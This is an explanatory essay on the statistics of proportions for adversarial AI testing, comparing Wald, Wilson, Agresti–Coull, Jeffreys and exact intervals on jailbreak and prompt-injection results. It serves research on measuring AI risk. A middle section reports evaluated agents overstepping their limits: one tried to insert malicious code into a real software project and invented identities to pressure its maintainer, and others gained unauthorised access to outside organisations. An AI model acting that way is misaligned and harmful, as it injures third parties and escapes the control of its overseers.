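# Estimating Risk from Adversarial Tests with the Statistics of Proportions

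## What does a finite number of attacks tell us about risk?

Adversarial testing is the practice of attacking a system to find out how it fails. In artificial intelligence, it is usually called red teaming. A common form is jailbreaking, in which the tester writes prompts meant to make a language model (a program that generates text in reply to a written request) do something its developer has tried to prevent. Some testers only want examples of failures, and a single success proves that a failure can happen. Others want to know how often it happens. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that testers increasingly report the share of attacks that succeeded and use it to argue that one system is safer than another. Using that share to predict future failures is a problem in the statistics of proportions, which deals with events that either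 happen or do not.

Suppose a bank plans to release a customer-service assistant built on a language model, and the assistant must never disclose one customer's account details to another. A tester collects a large pool of attack prompts, draws 200 at random, sends each one once, and reads the replies. The assistant discloses another customer's details in 2 of the 200 replies.

Each of the 200 attempts is a trial, in which the attack either succeeds or fails. A successful attack is the same event as a system failure. The attack success rate is the observed share of trials in which the attack succeeded, x/n, here 2/200, or 1%. The bank cares about the proportion p, the unknown probability that a trial drawn from the same source ends in a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a clinical trial. Doctors can count how many of the enrolled patients survived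 three years, but the claim that the treatment works is about patients who never enrolled.

The value of p depends on where the attacks come from. The target distribution is the set of attacks the bank wants to make a claim about, weighted by how often each occurs, presumably those that real customers and thieves will attempt. The tester's pool may differ from it and may even contain prompts that are not attacks. When Chouldechova and colleagues inspected the 160 "harmful" prompts behind a large published comparison of jailbreaks, they found requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the set's ten prompts on political activities, they judged that complying with only one would clearly breach OpenAI's usage policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. More trials on such a set would give a more precise estimate of p for that set, but not of p for the target distribution.

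### The binomial model

If p were known, the number of successes X in n trials would follow the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n,x) p^x (1−p)^(n−x)

Any particular sequence with x successes and n−x failures has probability p^x (1−p)^(n−x), and the factor C(n,x) is the number of such sequences. For 2 successes in 200 trials, there are 19,900. The formula gives a 27% chance of exactly 2 successes if p = 1%, about 5% if p = 0.2%, and about 4% if p = 3%. The observed count is therefore most likely if p is 1%, but it would be no great coincidence if p were 0.2% or 3%, which differ by a factor of fifteen.

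The formula holds under four assumptions, and adversarial testing can break every one of them:

- The tester fixes n in advance. Many testers instead stop when an attack works, or carry on until one does.
- The trials are independent, so that the outcome of one does not alter the chances of another. Fifty rewordings of the same trick tend to succeed or fail together.
- All trials share one p. Prompts differ greatly in how often they work. That does no damage if every trial uses a fresh random draw from the target distribution, since p is then the average over that distribution. It does matter when the tester picks a few prompts by hand or sends the same ones repeatedly.
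- The labels are correct. Someone or something, the judge, has to decide whether a reply counts as a disclosure, and judges make mistakes in both directions.

Under these assumptions, the attack success rate x/n equals p on average. Each trial has variance p(1−p), and the variances of independent trials add up, so the count X has variance np(1−p). Dividing the count by n gives x/n a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). The tester does not know p and substitutes the observed 1%, which gives √(0.01 × 0.99/200), or about 0.7 percentage points. The typical error is thus more than two thirds the size of the estimate. Halving that error would take 800 trials, four times as many, because the error is proportional to 1/√n.

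### What counts as one trial

The bank's tester sent 200 different prompts once each, so the unit is clear. Suppose instead that the tester had chosen 20 goals, such as "obtain a balance" or "obtain an address", and made ten attempts at each, with the two successes falling on different goals. The rate per attempt would still be 1%, but the rate per goal would be 2/20, or 10%. Researchers call both figures the attack success rate in published work. Chouldechova and colleagues call that name misleading because the rate usually counts goals rather than attacks.

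The choice of unit can change the answer a lot, as a real case shows. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that agents in one of its evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. An agent here is a language model that works through a task over many steps with access to tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. AISI had left the internet open to them and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks, and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer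 into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

If each run is a trial, the observed rate is 10/122, or 8%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 gives 0.16 actions per run, but this is an average count that can exceed one, so the binomial model does not apply to it. It estimates how much unsanctioned activity to expect from a batch of runs, while the 8% estimates how often a run goes wrong at all. A count of incidents would be lower than both the 10 runs and the 19 actions, since AISI traced most of the actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

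The 8% is an average over very different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The other two actions came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The remaining five models had none in 44 runs combined.

| Unit and scope | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one unsanctioned action, all models | 10 of 122 | 8% |
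| The same, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| The same, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| Unsanctioned actions per run, all models | 19 over 122 | 0.16 (an average, not a proportion) |

Even the runs of one model cannot safely be treated as binomial trials. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, which is a reason to doubt that the probability p was the same in every run. AISI also halted the related evaluations after discovering the behaviour, so the number of completed runs may depend on the behaviour being counted. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

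Later work on the same incident found a much higher rate using a different kind of trial. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted the task from a particular point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, against 0–13% for three other models. This is consistent with the 21%, because each replay starts when the run has already gone some way towards the attack. The 83% is therefore conditional on reaching that point, which most runs may never do. AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), used simulated replications of the evaluation. These are well suited to finding out why the model attacks, but they draw from another distribution of trials, so a rate from them would need its own label.

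### What "95% confidence" means

In the bank example, the tester has an estimate of 1% and wants to report a range. A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a procedure chosen beforehand, and its meaning comes from how that procedure performs over many possible tests. Coverage is the probability, for a given n and true p, that the procedure produces an interval containing p. To calculate it exactly, we find the interval for each possible count from 0 to n, then add up the binomial probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain p.

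A procedure's nominal level, such as 95%, is its stated coverage, and its actual coverage can differ. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the actual coverage of the interval found in most textbooks. With 100 trials and a nominal level of 95%, coverage is 95.2% if p is 0.106 and 91.1% if p is 0.107. Any ordinary procedure has some unevenness of this kind because the count can only take whole values.

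The 95% in a 95% interval is how often the procedure would produce an interval containing p, over all the tests that might have taken place. It is not the probability that p lies inside the particular interval a tester has computed. In this framework p is fixed and the interval varies from test to test, so a computed interval either contains p or does not. Suppose another tester draws 200 fresh prompts from the same pool and gets 14 successes. The Wilson method, one of the formulas that the next section explains, gives an interval from about 0.3% to 3.6% for the first test and from about 4% to 11% for the second. Such a pair is unlikely but possible, and both are valid 95% intervals. But p cannot have a 95% probability of lying in each, because the intervals do not overlap and the two probabilities would add up to more than 100%.

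The lower end of the range often matters little for a release decision, because nobody will object if the assistant turns out safer than the test suggested. The tester can then report a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, calculated by a method that gives a limit at or above p in at least 95% of tests, or approximately 95% for some methods. For 2 successes in 200 attempts, the exact version of this bound is 3.1%. If p were that high, a test of 200 attempts would yield two or fewer successes only about 5% of the time, and if p were higher, even less often.

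### Prior and posterior

Someone at the bank may still want to know how probable it is that *this* p is below, say, 3%. Bayesian statistics gives an answer by treating probability as credence, a degree of belief. It requires a prior, a distribution describing how plausible different values of p were before the test. Combining the prior with the test data gives the posterior, the updated distribution.

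For a proportion the convenient choice of prior is the beta distribution. Beta(a,b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1) (1−p)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a+b). The binomial probability of the data, seen as a function of p, is proportional to p^x (1−p)^(n−x). Multiplying the two just adds the exponents, so the update is a matter of counting:

Beta(a,b) becomes Beta(a+x, b+n−x)

The numbers a and b act like successes and failures that the analyst has already seen. With the uniform prior Beta(1,1), which treats all values of p as equally plausible, the bank's posterior is Beta(3,199), with a mean of 1.5%. A 95% credible interval, which contains 95% of the posterior probability, runs from 0.3% to 3.5%. Given the prior and the binomial model, it is correct to say that p lies in this range with probability 95%.

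The choice of prior matters when few attacks succeed. Suppose the bank had tested an earlier version of the assistant, found that it failed about 5% of the time, and decided to count that experience as 100 trials. Its prior would be Beta(5,95) and its posterior Beta(7,293), with a mean of 2.3% and a 95% credible interval from 0.9% to 4.3%. With this prior, the same 200 attempts lead to a noticeably worse assessment of the assistant. Whether the prior is sensible depends on how much the new version resembles the old one, which we can't determine from the test data.

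With a uniform prior, the credible interval nearly coincides with the Wilson confidence interval for the same data, which helps to explain why people confuse the two. The confidence procedure needs no prior, but we can't use it to say how probable any particular value of p is. The credible interval does support such a claim, though a reader who rejects the prior has no reason to accept it.

### From a probability to a risk

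These figures concern the probability of failure in a single trial. Risk also depends on how many such trials will occur in use and how much harm each failure does. In the simplest case, where the failure probability p is constant and each of m attacks does harm h if it succeeds, the expected harm is m × p × h.

Suppose the bank has two versions of its assistant. The first fails against 1% of attacks. It serves a small pilot group, faces 10,000 attacks a year, and can reveal nothing worse than an account balance, which costs £100 on average. We would expect 100 failures and £10,000 of harm a year. The second fails against only 0.1% of attacks, but it serves every customer, faces 500,000 attacks a year, and can transfer money, so each failure costs £2,000 on average. We would expect 500 failures and £1,000,000 of harm a year, a hundred times as much as from the first version. Even if each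 failure cost £100 in both versions, the second would still cause five times the expected harm because it faces 50 times as many attacks.

The factor m has to match the target distribution. In this example p is the probability of failure under attack, so m must count attacks. Multiplying p by all customer conversations, most of which are innocent, would greatly overstate the harm. Uncertainty about p also makes the expected number of failures uncertain. On the uniform-prior interval, the expected number of failures from 10,000 attacks on the pilot version ranges from 31 to 350.

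Very low rates need the same treatment. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. That is one incident per 47,002 runs, a rate several hundred times lower than the bank's 1%, but each incident was a break-in at an outside organisation, and a developer that runs evaluations by the hundred thousand should expect more than one. The incidents depended on a misconfiguration that left a supposedly sealed environment connected to the internet. The overall rate includes runs in which no such break-in was possible, so the rate among runs with the misconfiguration must be at least as high. That second rate is the relevant one for anyone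 about to run agents in an environment they have not checked for internet access.

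## Why does the textbook interval fail, and what replaces it?

The interval in most statistics textbooks is the Wald interval, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. It is easy to compute but works badly when few attacks succeed. For the bank's 2 successes in 200 trials, it runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, although a probability cannot be negative. The more serious problem is that the upper limit is too low.

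### Where the Wald interval comes from

Let p̂ stand for the observed rate x/n. By the central limit theorem, the total of many independent trials approximately follows a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. The standardised error

(p̂ − p) / √(p(1−p)/n)

therefore lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in about 95% of tests. The number 1.96, which we call z, leaves 2.5% of the normal distribution in each tail. To get the Wald interval, we put p̂ in place of the unknown p in the denominator and solve for the p that remains in the numerator:

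p̂ ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n)

The textbook interval relies on two approximations: it uses a normal curve for the distribution of the count and an estimated standard error in place of the true one. The second is especially poor at low rates, because the estimated rate and its standard error depend on the same count. If a tester sees too few successes, the estimate is too low and the standard error is too small, so the interval is too narrow and centered too low. With no successes, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is the single point 0.

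With the bank's standard error of 0.70 percentage points, the interval extends 1.38 points in each direction from the estimate of 1%, so its lower limit is −0.38%. The lower limit is also negative in any test of 14 or more trials with one, two or three successes. A tester can cut the interval off at zero, but the upper limit stays at 2.38%.

### How far coverage falls

Brown and colleagues calculated the exact coverage of the 95% Wald interval for many combinations of n and p. At p = 0.5, where the normal curve should fit best, coverage is 95.1% with 17 trials, 90.4% with 18, and only 91.9% with 40.

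The count can only take whole values, so coverage jumps whenever the interval for one of those values starts or stops containing the true proportion. If the true proportion is 0.5, then with 17 trials the counts from 5 to 12 give intervals that contain it, and their combined probability is 95.1%. With 18 trials, only the counts from 6 to 12 do, and their combined probability is 90.4%.

The jumps are larger when p is small. At p = 0.005, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at n = 591 and then drops to 79.2% at n = 592. The drop occurs because the interval for one success no longer contains the true value of 0.5%. Its upper limit is 0.5006% at 591 trials and 0.4997% at 592. The probability of exactly one success is 15.3%, which accounts for the entire drop. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at n = 953 and then falls to 85.2% at n = 954, with similar drops at 1,279, 1,583 and 1,876 trials.

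The second cause is skewness. With 592 trials and p = 0.005, we expect about three successes. The count can't fall more than three below that but can rise far above it, so its distribution is lopsided, while the Wald interval is symmetric. A tester sees zero or one success 20.4% of the time, and in both cases the whole interval lies below the true rate. The whole interval lies above the true rate only when there are nine or more successes, which happens 0.3% of the time. When the interval misses the true rate, it therefore nearly always understates the risk, which is the worse error in a safety test. Brown and colleagues consider discreteness the larger source of error for two-sided intervals and note that skewness can matter more for one-sided bounds.

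### Why the usual rules do not help

Textbook authors know that the interval has problems and attach conditions to it. Brown and colleagues looked at 11 popular texts and found conditions such as these:

- np and n(1−p) are both at least 5 (or 10)
- np(1−p) is at least 5 (or 10)
- np̂ and n(1−p̂) are both at least 5 (or 10)
- n is at least 50, unless p is very small

The first two conditions depend on p, which the tester doesn't know, so the tester cannot check them. Even when they are satisfied, coverage can fall below 95%. With p = 0.5 and 40 trials, np is 20 and np(1−p) is 10, yet coverage is 91.9%. Running more trials does not solve the problem. Brown and colleagues show that the lowest coverage among all p for which np and n(1−p) are at least 5 tends to a limit of no more than about 87% as n grows. Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 raises that bound to only 92.6%.

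The tester can check the third condition, but whether it holds depends on the data. Coverage is calculated over all possible test results, including those that fail the condition, so checking one test's result cannot guarantee coverage. The condition is also of little use to the bank, where np̂ is 2, because it rules out the Wald interval without providing a replacement.

The interval can fail at such large sample sizes because the theorem behind it, which says that coverage approaches 95% as n grows, assumes that p stays fixed. For any fixed n, coverage approaches 0 as p approaches 0. A developer who keeps improving a system while running the same number of attacks therefore moves towards the region where the interval is least reliable.

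### The Wilson interval

E. B. Wilson published a better interval in 1927. It still relies on the normal curve but drops the second approximation. For each candidate value of p, we ask whether the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error which that candidate implies:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1−p)/n)

The candidates that pass make up the interval. To find them, we square both sides and multiply by n:

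n(p̂ − p)² ≤ z²p(1−p)

Expanding this and collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic:

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² ≤ 0

The inequality holds between the two roots, which the standard formula for quadratic equations supplies. Since np̂ is just the count x, they are:

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z/(n + z²)) × √(np̂(1−p̂) + z²/4)

For the bank, z² is 3.84, so the centre is 3.92/203.84, or 1.92%. The interval extends 1.65 points either way, from 0.27% to 3.57%.

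If the true failure rate were p = 3%, we would expect 6 successes with a standard deviation of 2.4. The observed 2 is about 1.7 standard deviations below that, so the Wilson interval includes 3%. The Wald interval uses the standard deviation estimated from the data, which is only 1.4. The same shortfall of 4 is then 2.8 standard deviations, so the Wald interval excludes 3%, even though that rate is quite compatible with the test results.

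The Wilson interval cannot extend below 0 or above 1, because p(1−p) is negative for any p outside that range and the squared difference between p̂ and p cannot be less than a negative number. The interval's centre is a weighted average of p̂ and one half, with weights n and z², which is close to the observed proportion after adding two successes and two failures to the data. The best single estimate of the bank's rate is still 1%, and 1.92% is only the midpoint of an interval that is not symmetric around that estimate.

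### Two alternatives

Alan Agresti and Brent Coull proposed a simpler version in 1998. They keep the Wilson centre, p̃ = (x + z²/2)/(n + z²), and build a Wald interval around it:

p̃ ± z√(p̃(1−p̃)/(n + z²))

At the 95% level, the Agresti–Coull interval is nearly the same as adding two successes and two failures and using the textbook formula, so it is easy to compute by hand. For the bank it gives 0.04% to 3.81%. It always contains the Wilson interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, compared five intervals using approximations that improve as n grows, and found this one the longest. The extra length gives it somewhat higher coverage. Its lower limit can still fall below zero, as it would if the bank had one success instead of two.

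The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian statistics. Its prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), counts as half a success and half a failure, so the posterior is Beta(x+1/2, n−x+1/2). The limits are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the posterior, except that the lower limit is 0 if no attack succeeds and the upper limit is 1 if every attack does. For the bank, the posterior is Beta(2.5, 198.5) and the interval runs from 0.21% to 3.17%. Anyone who accepts the prior can read the Jeffreys interval as a credible interval, but Brown and colleagues judge it by its coverage, as they do the other intervals.

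The table shows each interval for the bank's data, along with the coverage of a nominal 95% interval in a test of 200 trials at two possible values of p.

| Interval | 2 successes in 200 | Coverage if p = 1% | Coverage if p = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.38% to 2.38% | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| Wilson | 0.27% to 3.57% | 94.8% | 96.8% |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.04% to 3.81% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Jeffreys | 0.21% to 3.17% | 98.4% | 91.9% |

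The Wald interval does worst in both columns. The order of the other three depends on p, because discreteness affects them too.

### Which one to use

For 40 trials or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval. Above 40, they find little difference between those two and the Agresti–Coull interval, and recommend Agresti–Coull because it is the easiest to present. Agresti and Coull, commenting on the paper, preferred the Wilson interval for practical work and their own for elementary teaching. The Wilson interval seems right for adversarial testing, because it is shorter than Agresti–Coull and software computes all three instantly, so simplicity matters little.

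Other commentators objected that none of the three guarantees 95% coverage for every p, whereas the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval does. Brown and colleagues replied that 95% should mean approximately 95%, as it does in most of modern statistics. Testers should choose a method before they see the data, because computing all the intervals and reporting the lowest upper limit reduces coverage.

The Wilson interval covers poorly when p is very close to 0 or 1. In large samples, its coverage stays at about 92% or better as long as the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least one. Below that, coverage drops sharply in places and can be as low as 83.8% at p = 0.1765/n. With 200 trials, that is a true rate of about 0.09%. At this rate, about 84% of tests produce no successes, and their intervals contain p. The rest produce at least one success, and even one puts the lower limit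 just above p. These errors overstate the risk, so they are less worrying for a release decision than those of the Wald interval.

To correct the lower limit after one, two or three successes, Brown and colleagues calculate it from the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when events are rare. This would reduce the bank's lower limit from 0.27% to 0.18% and leave the upper limit unchanged.

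The Jeffreys interval's coverage also dips near 0. Brown and colleagues trace these dips to an upper limit that is too low when no attack has succeeded, an error that understates the risk. With 30 trials and no successes, their correction raises the upper limit from 8.0% to 11.6%. A tester who expects few or no successes should therefore not use the unmodified Jeffreys interval.

### Evidence from language-model evaluation

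The Wald interval is still part of the standard advice for testing language models. In a summary of its paper on the subject, Anthropic encourages researchers to report the standard error from the central limit theorem and to form a 95% interval by going 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean. On pass-or-fail data, this amounts to the Wald interval. Anthropic also recommends clustered standard errors to account for related questions.

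Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this advice is wrong for tests with fewer than a few hundred items (CLT stands for central limit theorem and LLM for large language model). On one real test of 20 tool-use questions, they found Wald intervals that shrank to a point or ran outside the range 0 to 1. Developers increasingly use small, specialised tests because good questions are expensive to write.

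Measuring coverage requires data with a known true rate, so they simulated the data. They drew 100 success probabilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They computed intervals by several methods, at 100 nominal levels between 80% and 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true probability. They repeated the experiment five times.

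Even with 100 items, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data, also missed it too often. If no attack has succeeded, the bootstrap has no successes to resample, so its interval shrinks to zero just as the Wald interval does. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to their nominal coverage even in the small datasets, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

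The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all values of p, and it understates the Wald interval's problem at low attack success rates. Only about 2% of the simulated probabilities were below 2%, the range where a developer would hope to find a well-defended system. With 100 trials and p = 1%, a test has a 37% chance of producing no successes, so the interval's coverage is about 63%. Other simulations used different true rates, including fixed values of 50%, 80% and 95%. A 95% success rate is equivalent to a 5% failure rate, which is still well above the bank's 1%.

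Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation is good enough when its assumptions hold. But they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a sample is large enough. They chose the phrase "a few hundred" to avoid suggesting a sharp threshold. The collapse at 592 trials supports them, since it shows that no fixed number of trials is enough for every p.

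Another objection to Bayesian intervals is that they depend on a suitable prior. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), a review of the field, reports that their coverage is adequate when the analyst can specify one. Bowyer and colleagues tested a mismatched prior by keeping the uniform prior while drawing the true rates from narrower distributions. The Bayesian intervals became too wide in small samples, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the sample size grew. The Wilson interval doesn't have this problem because it needs no prior.

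When two models answer the same questions, a paired analysis can cancel out the differences in difficulty between questions, and Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian method for this. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports from simulations that the method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. Bowyer and colleagues still warn against the central limit theorem at that sample size, so a tester with 200 shared prompts should be careful with the Bayesian method. The criticism does not affect the interval for a single rate. Arawjo agrees that existing guidance relies too heavily on the Wald interval and that researchers should avoid bootstrap intervals in small samples.

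### What attack studies report

Several recent attack studies use the Wilson interval. *Automating Deception* (2025), a study of jailbreaks spread over several messages, reports one for every success rate. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), which tests defences against jailbreaks, uses it because several of its rates are close to 0 or 1. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), on attacks against models that accept images as well as text, gives the same reason. For one of its rates, 9% of 100 trials, the Wilson interval is 4.8% to 16.2%, while the Wald interval would have been 3.4% to 14.6%.

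The difference is greater when every attack fails. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. With one defence in place, the model took no unsafe action in 240 attack scenarios. The study gives a Wilson upper limit of 1.58%, whereas the Wald upper limit would be zero.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) also studies prompt injection and runs many of its attacks just 20 times each against a given model. With no successes in 20 trials, the Wilson upper limit is still 16%. The study also warns that its success rates vary for three reasons, including the wording of the attack, and that the Wilson interval captures only one of them. It therefore treats its pooled rates as descriptions of the tests it ran. The same warning applies to all these figures, because a better formula for the binomial model doesn't correct for trials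 that don't fit the model.

Other studies use the bootstrap. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) applies it to the rate at which detectors miss prompt injections. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applies it to the share of 100 harmful behaviours that an attacker can elicit at least once in repeated attempts, but states that the resulting intervals are not calibrated. In its simulation, where each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attacker made 100 attempts per behaviour, the nominal 95% interval contained the true share in only 4% of simulated datasets. The intervals were too low because resampling can remove a behaviour's only success but cannot add one to a behaviour that had none.

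Many researchers report no uncertainty. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers include any statistics. *LongPIBench* (2026) tabulates success rates for prompt injections in long documents but gives no intervals, and *BrowseSafe++* (2026) does the same for attacks on web-browsing agents.

When a paper omits the interval, a reader who knows the number of trials can often compute it. *BrowseSafe++* reports that the original injections, before the attacker adapted, succeeded on 0.49% of 1,024 tasks against GPT-5.5 and on 0.59% against Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates correspond to 5 and 6 successes, so the apparent difference between the two models comes from one success. The Wilson intervals are 0.21% to 1.14% and 0.27% to 1.27%.

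## What does an exact interval guarantee, and what does it cost?

The Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Jeffreys intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time, but noticeably less often for some rates. A bank that has to defend its figures to a regulator may want coverage of at least 95% whatever the true rate is. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published an interval with this property in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of a normal curve. But its coverage is usually higher than 95%, which makes the interval longer.

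### Building the interval

For each candidate value of p, we check whether the observed count would be surprisingly low or surprisingly high if that value were true. We use a one-sided test for each direction and give each test half of the permitted 5% error.

The bank saw 2 successes in 200 trials. If p were 3%, two or fewer successes would occur 5.9% of the time, which is not rare enough to rule that value out. If p were 4%, they would occur only 1.2% of the time, so 4% is too high. The upper limit is the value at which this probability is exactly 2.5%, and it is 3.57%. For the lower limit, we look for the p at which two *or more* successes would occur exactly 2.5% of the time, and it is 0.12%. In general, with α for the permitted error (here 0.05), the two limits solve:

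P(X ≥ x | p_L) = α/2

P(X ≤ x | p_U) = α/2

If no attack succeeds, the lower limit is 0, and if every attack succeeds, the upper limit is 1.

These equations have a convenient solution. Imagine simulating each trial by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and counting a success if it is below p. There are x or more successes exactly when the x-th smallest of the n numbers is below p, and that number follows a Beta(x, n−x+1) distribution. The lower limit is therefore a quantile of this distribution, and the same argument with x+1 in place of x gives the upper limit:

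p_L = the α/2 quantile of Beta(x, n−x+1)

p_U = the 1−α/2 quantile of Beta(x+1, n−x)

For the bank, the two distributions are Beta(2,199) and Beta(3,198). An analyst with a uniform prior would use Beta(3,199) for both limits. Deleting one success from the data would give that analyst the exact lower limit, and deleting one failure instead would give the exact upper limit. Thulin (2013) points out this link between the exact and Bayesian intervals in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*.

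### Why coverage cannot fall below the nominal level

For any true value of p, the upper limit falls below p with probability less than α/2. The probability of seeing x or fewer successes falls as p rises, and it equals α/2 when p is at the upper limit for x. The upper limit for x is therefore below the true p exactly when P(X ≤ x | p) is less than α/2. If x* is the largest count for which this holds, the upper limit is too low exactly when the tester sees x* or fewer successes, which has probability less than α/2. If no such count exists, the upper limit is never too low.

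The same argument shows that the lower limit is too high with probability less than α/2, so the interval misses p with probability less than α. The proof assumes the binomial model, but it uses no approximation and holds for any n and p.

Coverage is usually well above 95% because the count can only take whole values. Suppose the bank's true rate is 1%. Five or more successes in 200 trials would occur 5.2% of the time, and six or more 1.6% of the time. No cut-off gives exactly the 2.5% error allowed on each side, so the procedure uses six. Zero successes would occur 13.4% of the time, which is more than 2.5%, so the upper limit never falls below 1%. The total error is therefore 1.6%, and coverage is 98.4%.

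Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, point out that when p is close enough to 0 or 1, the interval can miss p on only one side, so a nominal 95% interval has coverage of at least 97.5%. With 200 trials, this applies to every true rate below 1.8%, the range in which the developer of a well-defended system hopes the true rate lies. With five trials or fewer, it applies to every rate.

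### A small test: 3 in 10 against 6 in 10

Exact intervals are most useful in small tests, where approximations are least reliable. In 2026 AISI reported how often AI models completed an attack on a simulated network. One checkpoint (a saved version of a model) completed it in 3 of 10 runs, and a later checkpoint did so in 6 of 10. The observed success rate doubled, but the exact intervals overlap, at about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the second.

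The intervals overlap a great deal, but overlap is not a proper test of whether two rates differ, as Fisher's exact test is. Nine of the 20 runs succeeded. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, every way of dividing those 20 runs into two groups of ten would have been equally likely, and in 37% of the divisions the successes split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. With a p-value of 0.37, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. This does not show that the checkpoints are equally capable, because a test with only ten runs per checkpoint would miss most real improvements.

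With four times as many runs and the same rates, the results would be 12 of 40 and 24 of 40. The exact intervals would still overlap slightly (17% to 47% and 43% to 75%), but Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.01. Overlapping intervals are therefore not enough reason to dismiss a difference.

### What the guarantee costs

Thulin derived a formula for the average length of the exact interval. Leaving out terms that matter only in small samples, it is:

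expected length ≈ 2z√(p(1−p)/n) + 1/n

The first term is the length the normal approximation gives. Thulin found that the second term, 1/n, is also approximately the extra length compared with the Wilson, Agresti–Coull or Jeffreys interval. This term depends on neither p nor the confidence level, even though the lengths themselves depend heavily on both.

With 200 trials, the formula gives an extra length of half a percentage point. That is about right for the bank's exact and Jeffreys intervals, which are 3.45 and 2.96 points long, a difference of 0.49. It is too high for the Wilson interval, which is 3.30 points long, only 0.15 shorter than the exact one, because the formula omits terms that matter at such a low rate. The exact and Wilson intervals have the same upper limit, 3.57%, so the bank would report the same worst case with either method. The exact interval is longer than the Wilson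 interval only because its lower limit is 0.12% instead of 0.27%.

A tester can also use more trials to get the guarantee at the same interval length. For an expected length of 5 percentage points when p is 5%, Thulin's formula gives 331 trials for the exact interval (the true minimum is 329), and the usual formula for the Jeffreys interval gives 292. For a target length d, the exact interval needs about 2/d more trials, or 40 in this case. At a given length, this increase is about the same for any p, so it is proportionally larger when p is low and fewer trials are needed to begin with. For a length of 2 points at p = 1%, the formulas give about 380 trials for Jeffreys and 95 more for the exact interval, an increase of a quarter, though the formulas are less accurate at such low rates.

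The extra trials an exact interval needs are a minor burden for a tester who can send thousands of prompts cheaply, but a serious one when each trial runs for many hours or a person has to read every transcript.

### Is the guarantee worth having?

Agresti and Coull argued in their 1998 paper, "Approximate is better than 'exact'", that the exact interval is too long because its coverage is too high. Brown and colleagues agreed, calling the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". They would not use it unless the guarantee is required, and even then they would prefer a shorter exact method.

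Several statisticians who commented on their paper disagreed. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected to treating coverage that is too high as equally bad as coverage that is too low, and asked how much longer the guarantee makes the intervals. They compared two of the shorter exact methods with the approximate intervals at n = 25. The exact intervals were shorter on average than the Wilson interval for p below 0.1 or above 0.9. They did worst at p = 0.5, where they were only 0.025 longer than the Jeffreys interval. In their rejoinder, Brown and colleagues answered that the exact intervals could be 8% to 10% longer on average than the approximate ones, a difference they did not consider negligible.

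Corcoran and Mehta's result matters for safety testing because p is usually small there. At low rates, a tester who uses a method other than Clopper–Pearson faces less of a trade-off between a guarantee and a short interval.

Brown and colleagues also argued that most statistical models are only approximately true, so coverage calculated from them is approximate too. I find this argument stronger for adversarial tests. They conceded that the binomial model is sometimes an exception, and Thulin relies on that exception to defend exact methods. His defence is fair when an inspector draws items at random from a large batch, but when a tester sends fifty variants of one trick, the trials are not independent and the proof of coverage no longer applies. The resulting error can be much larger than the few points of coverage that separate the exact interval from Wilson's.

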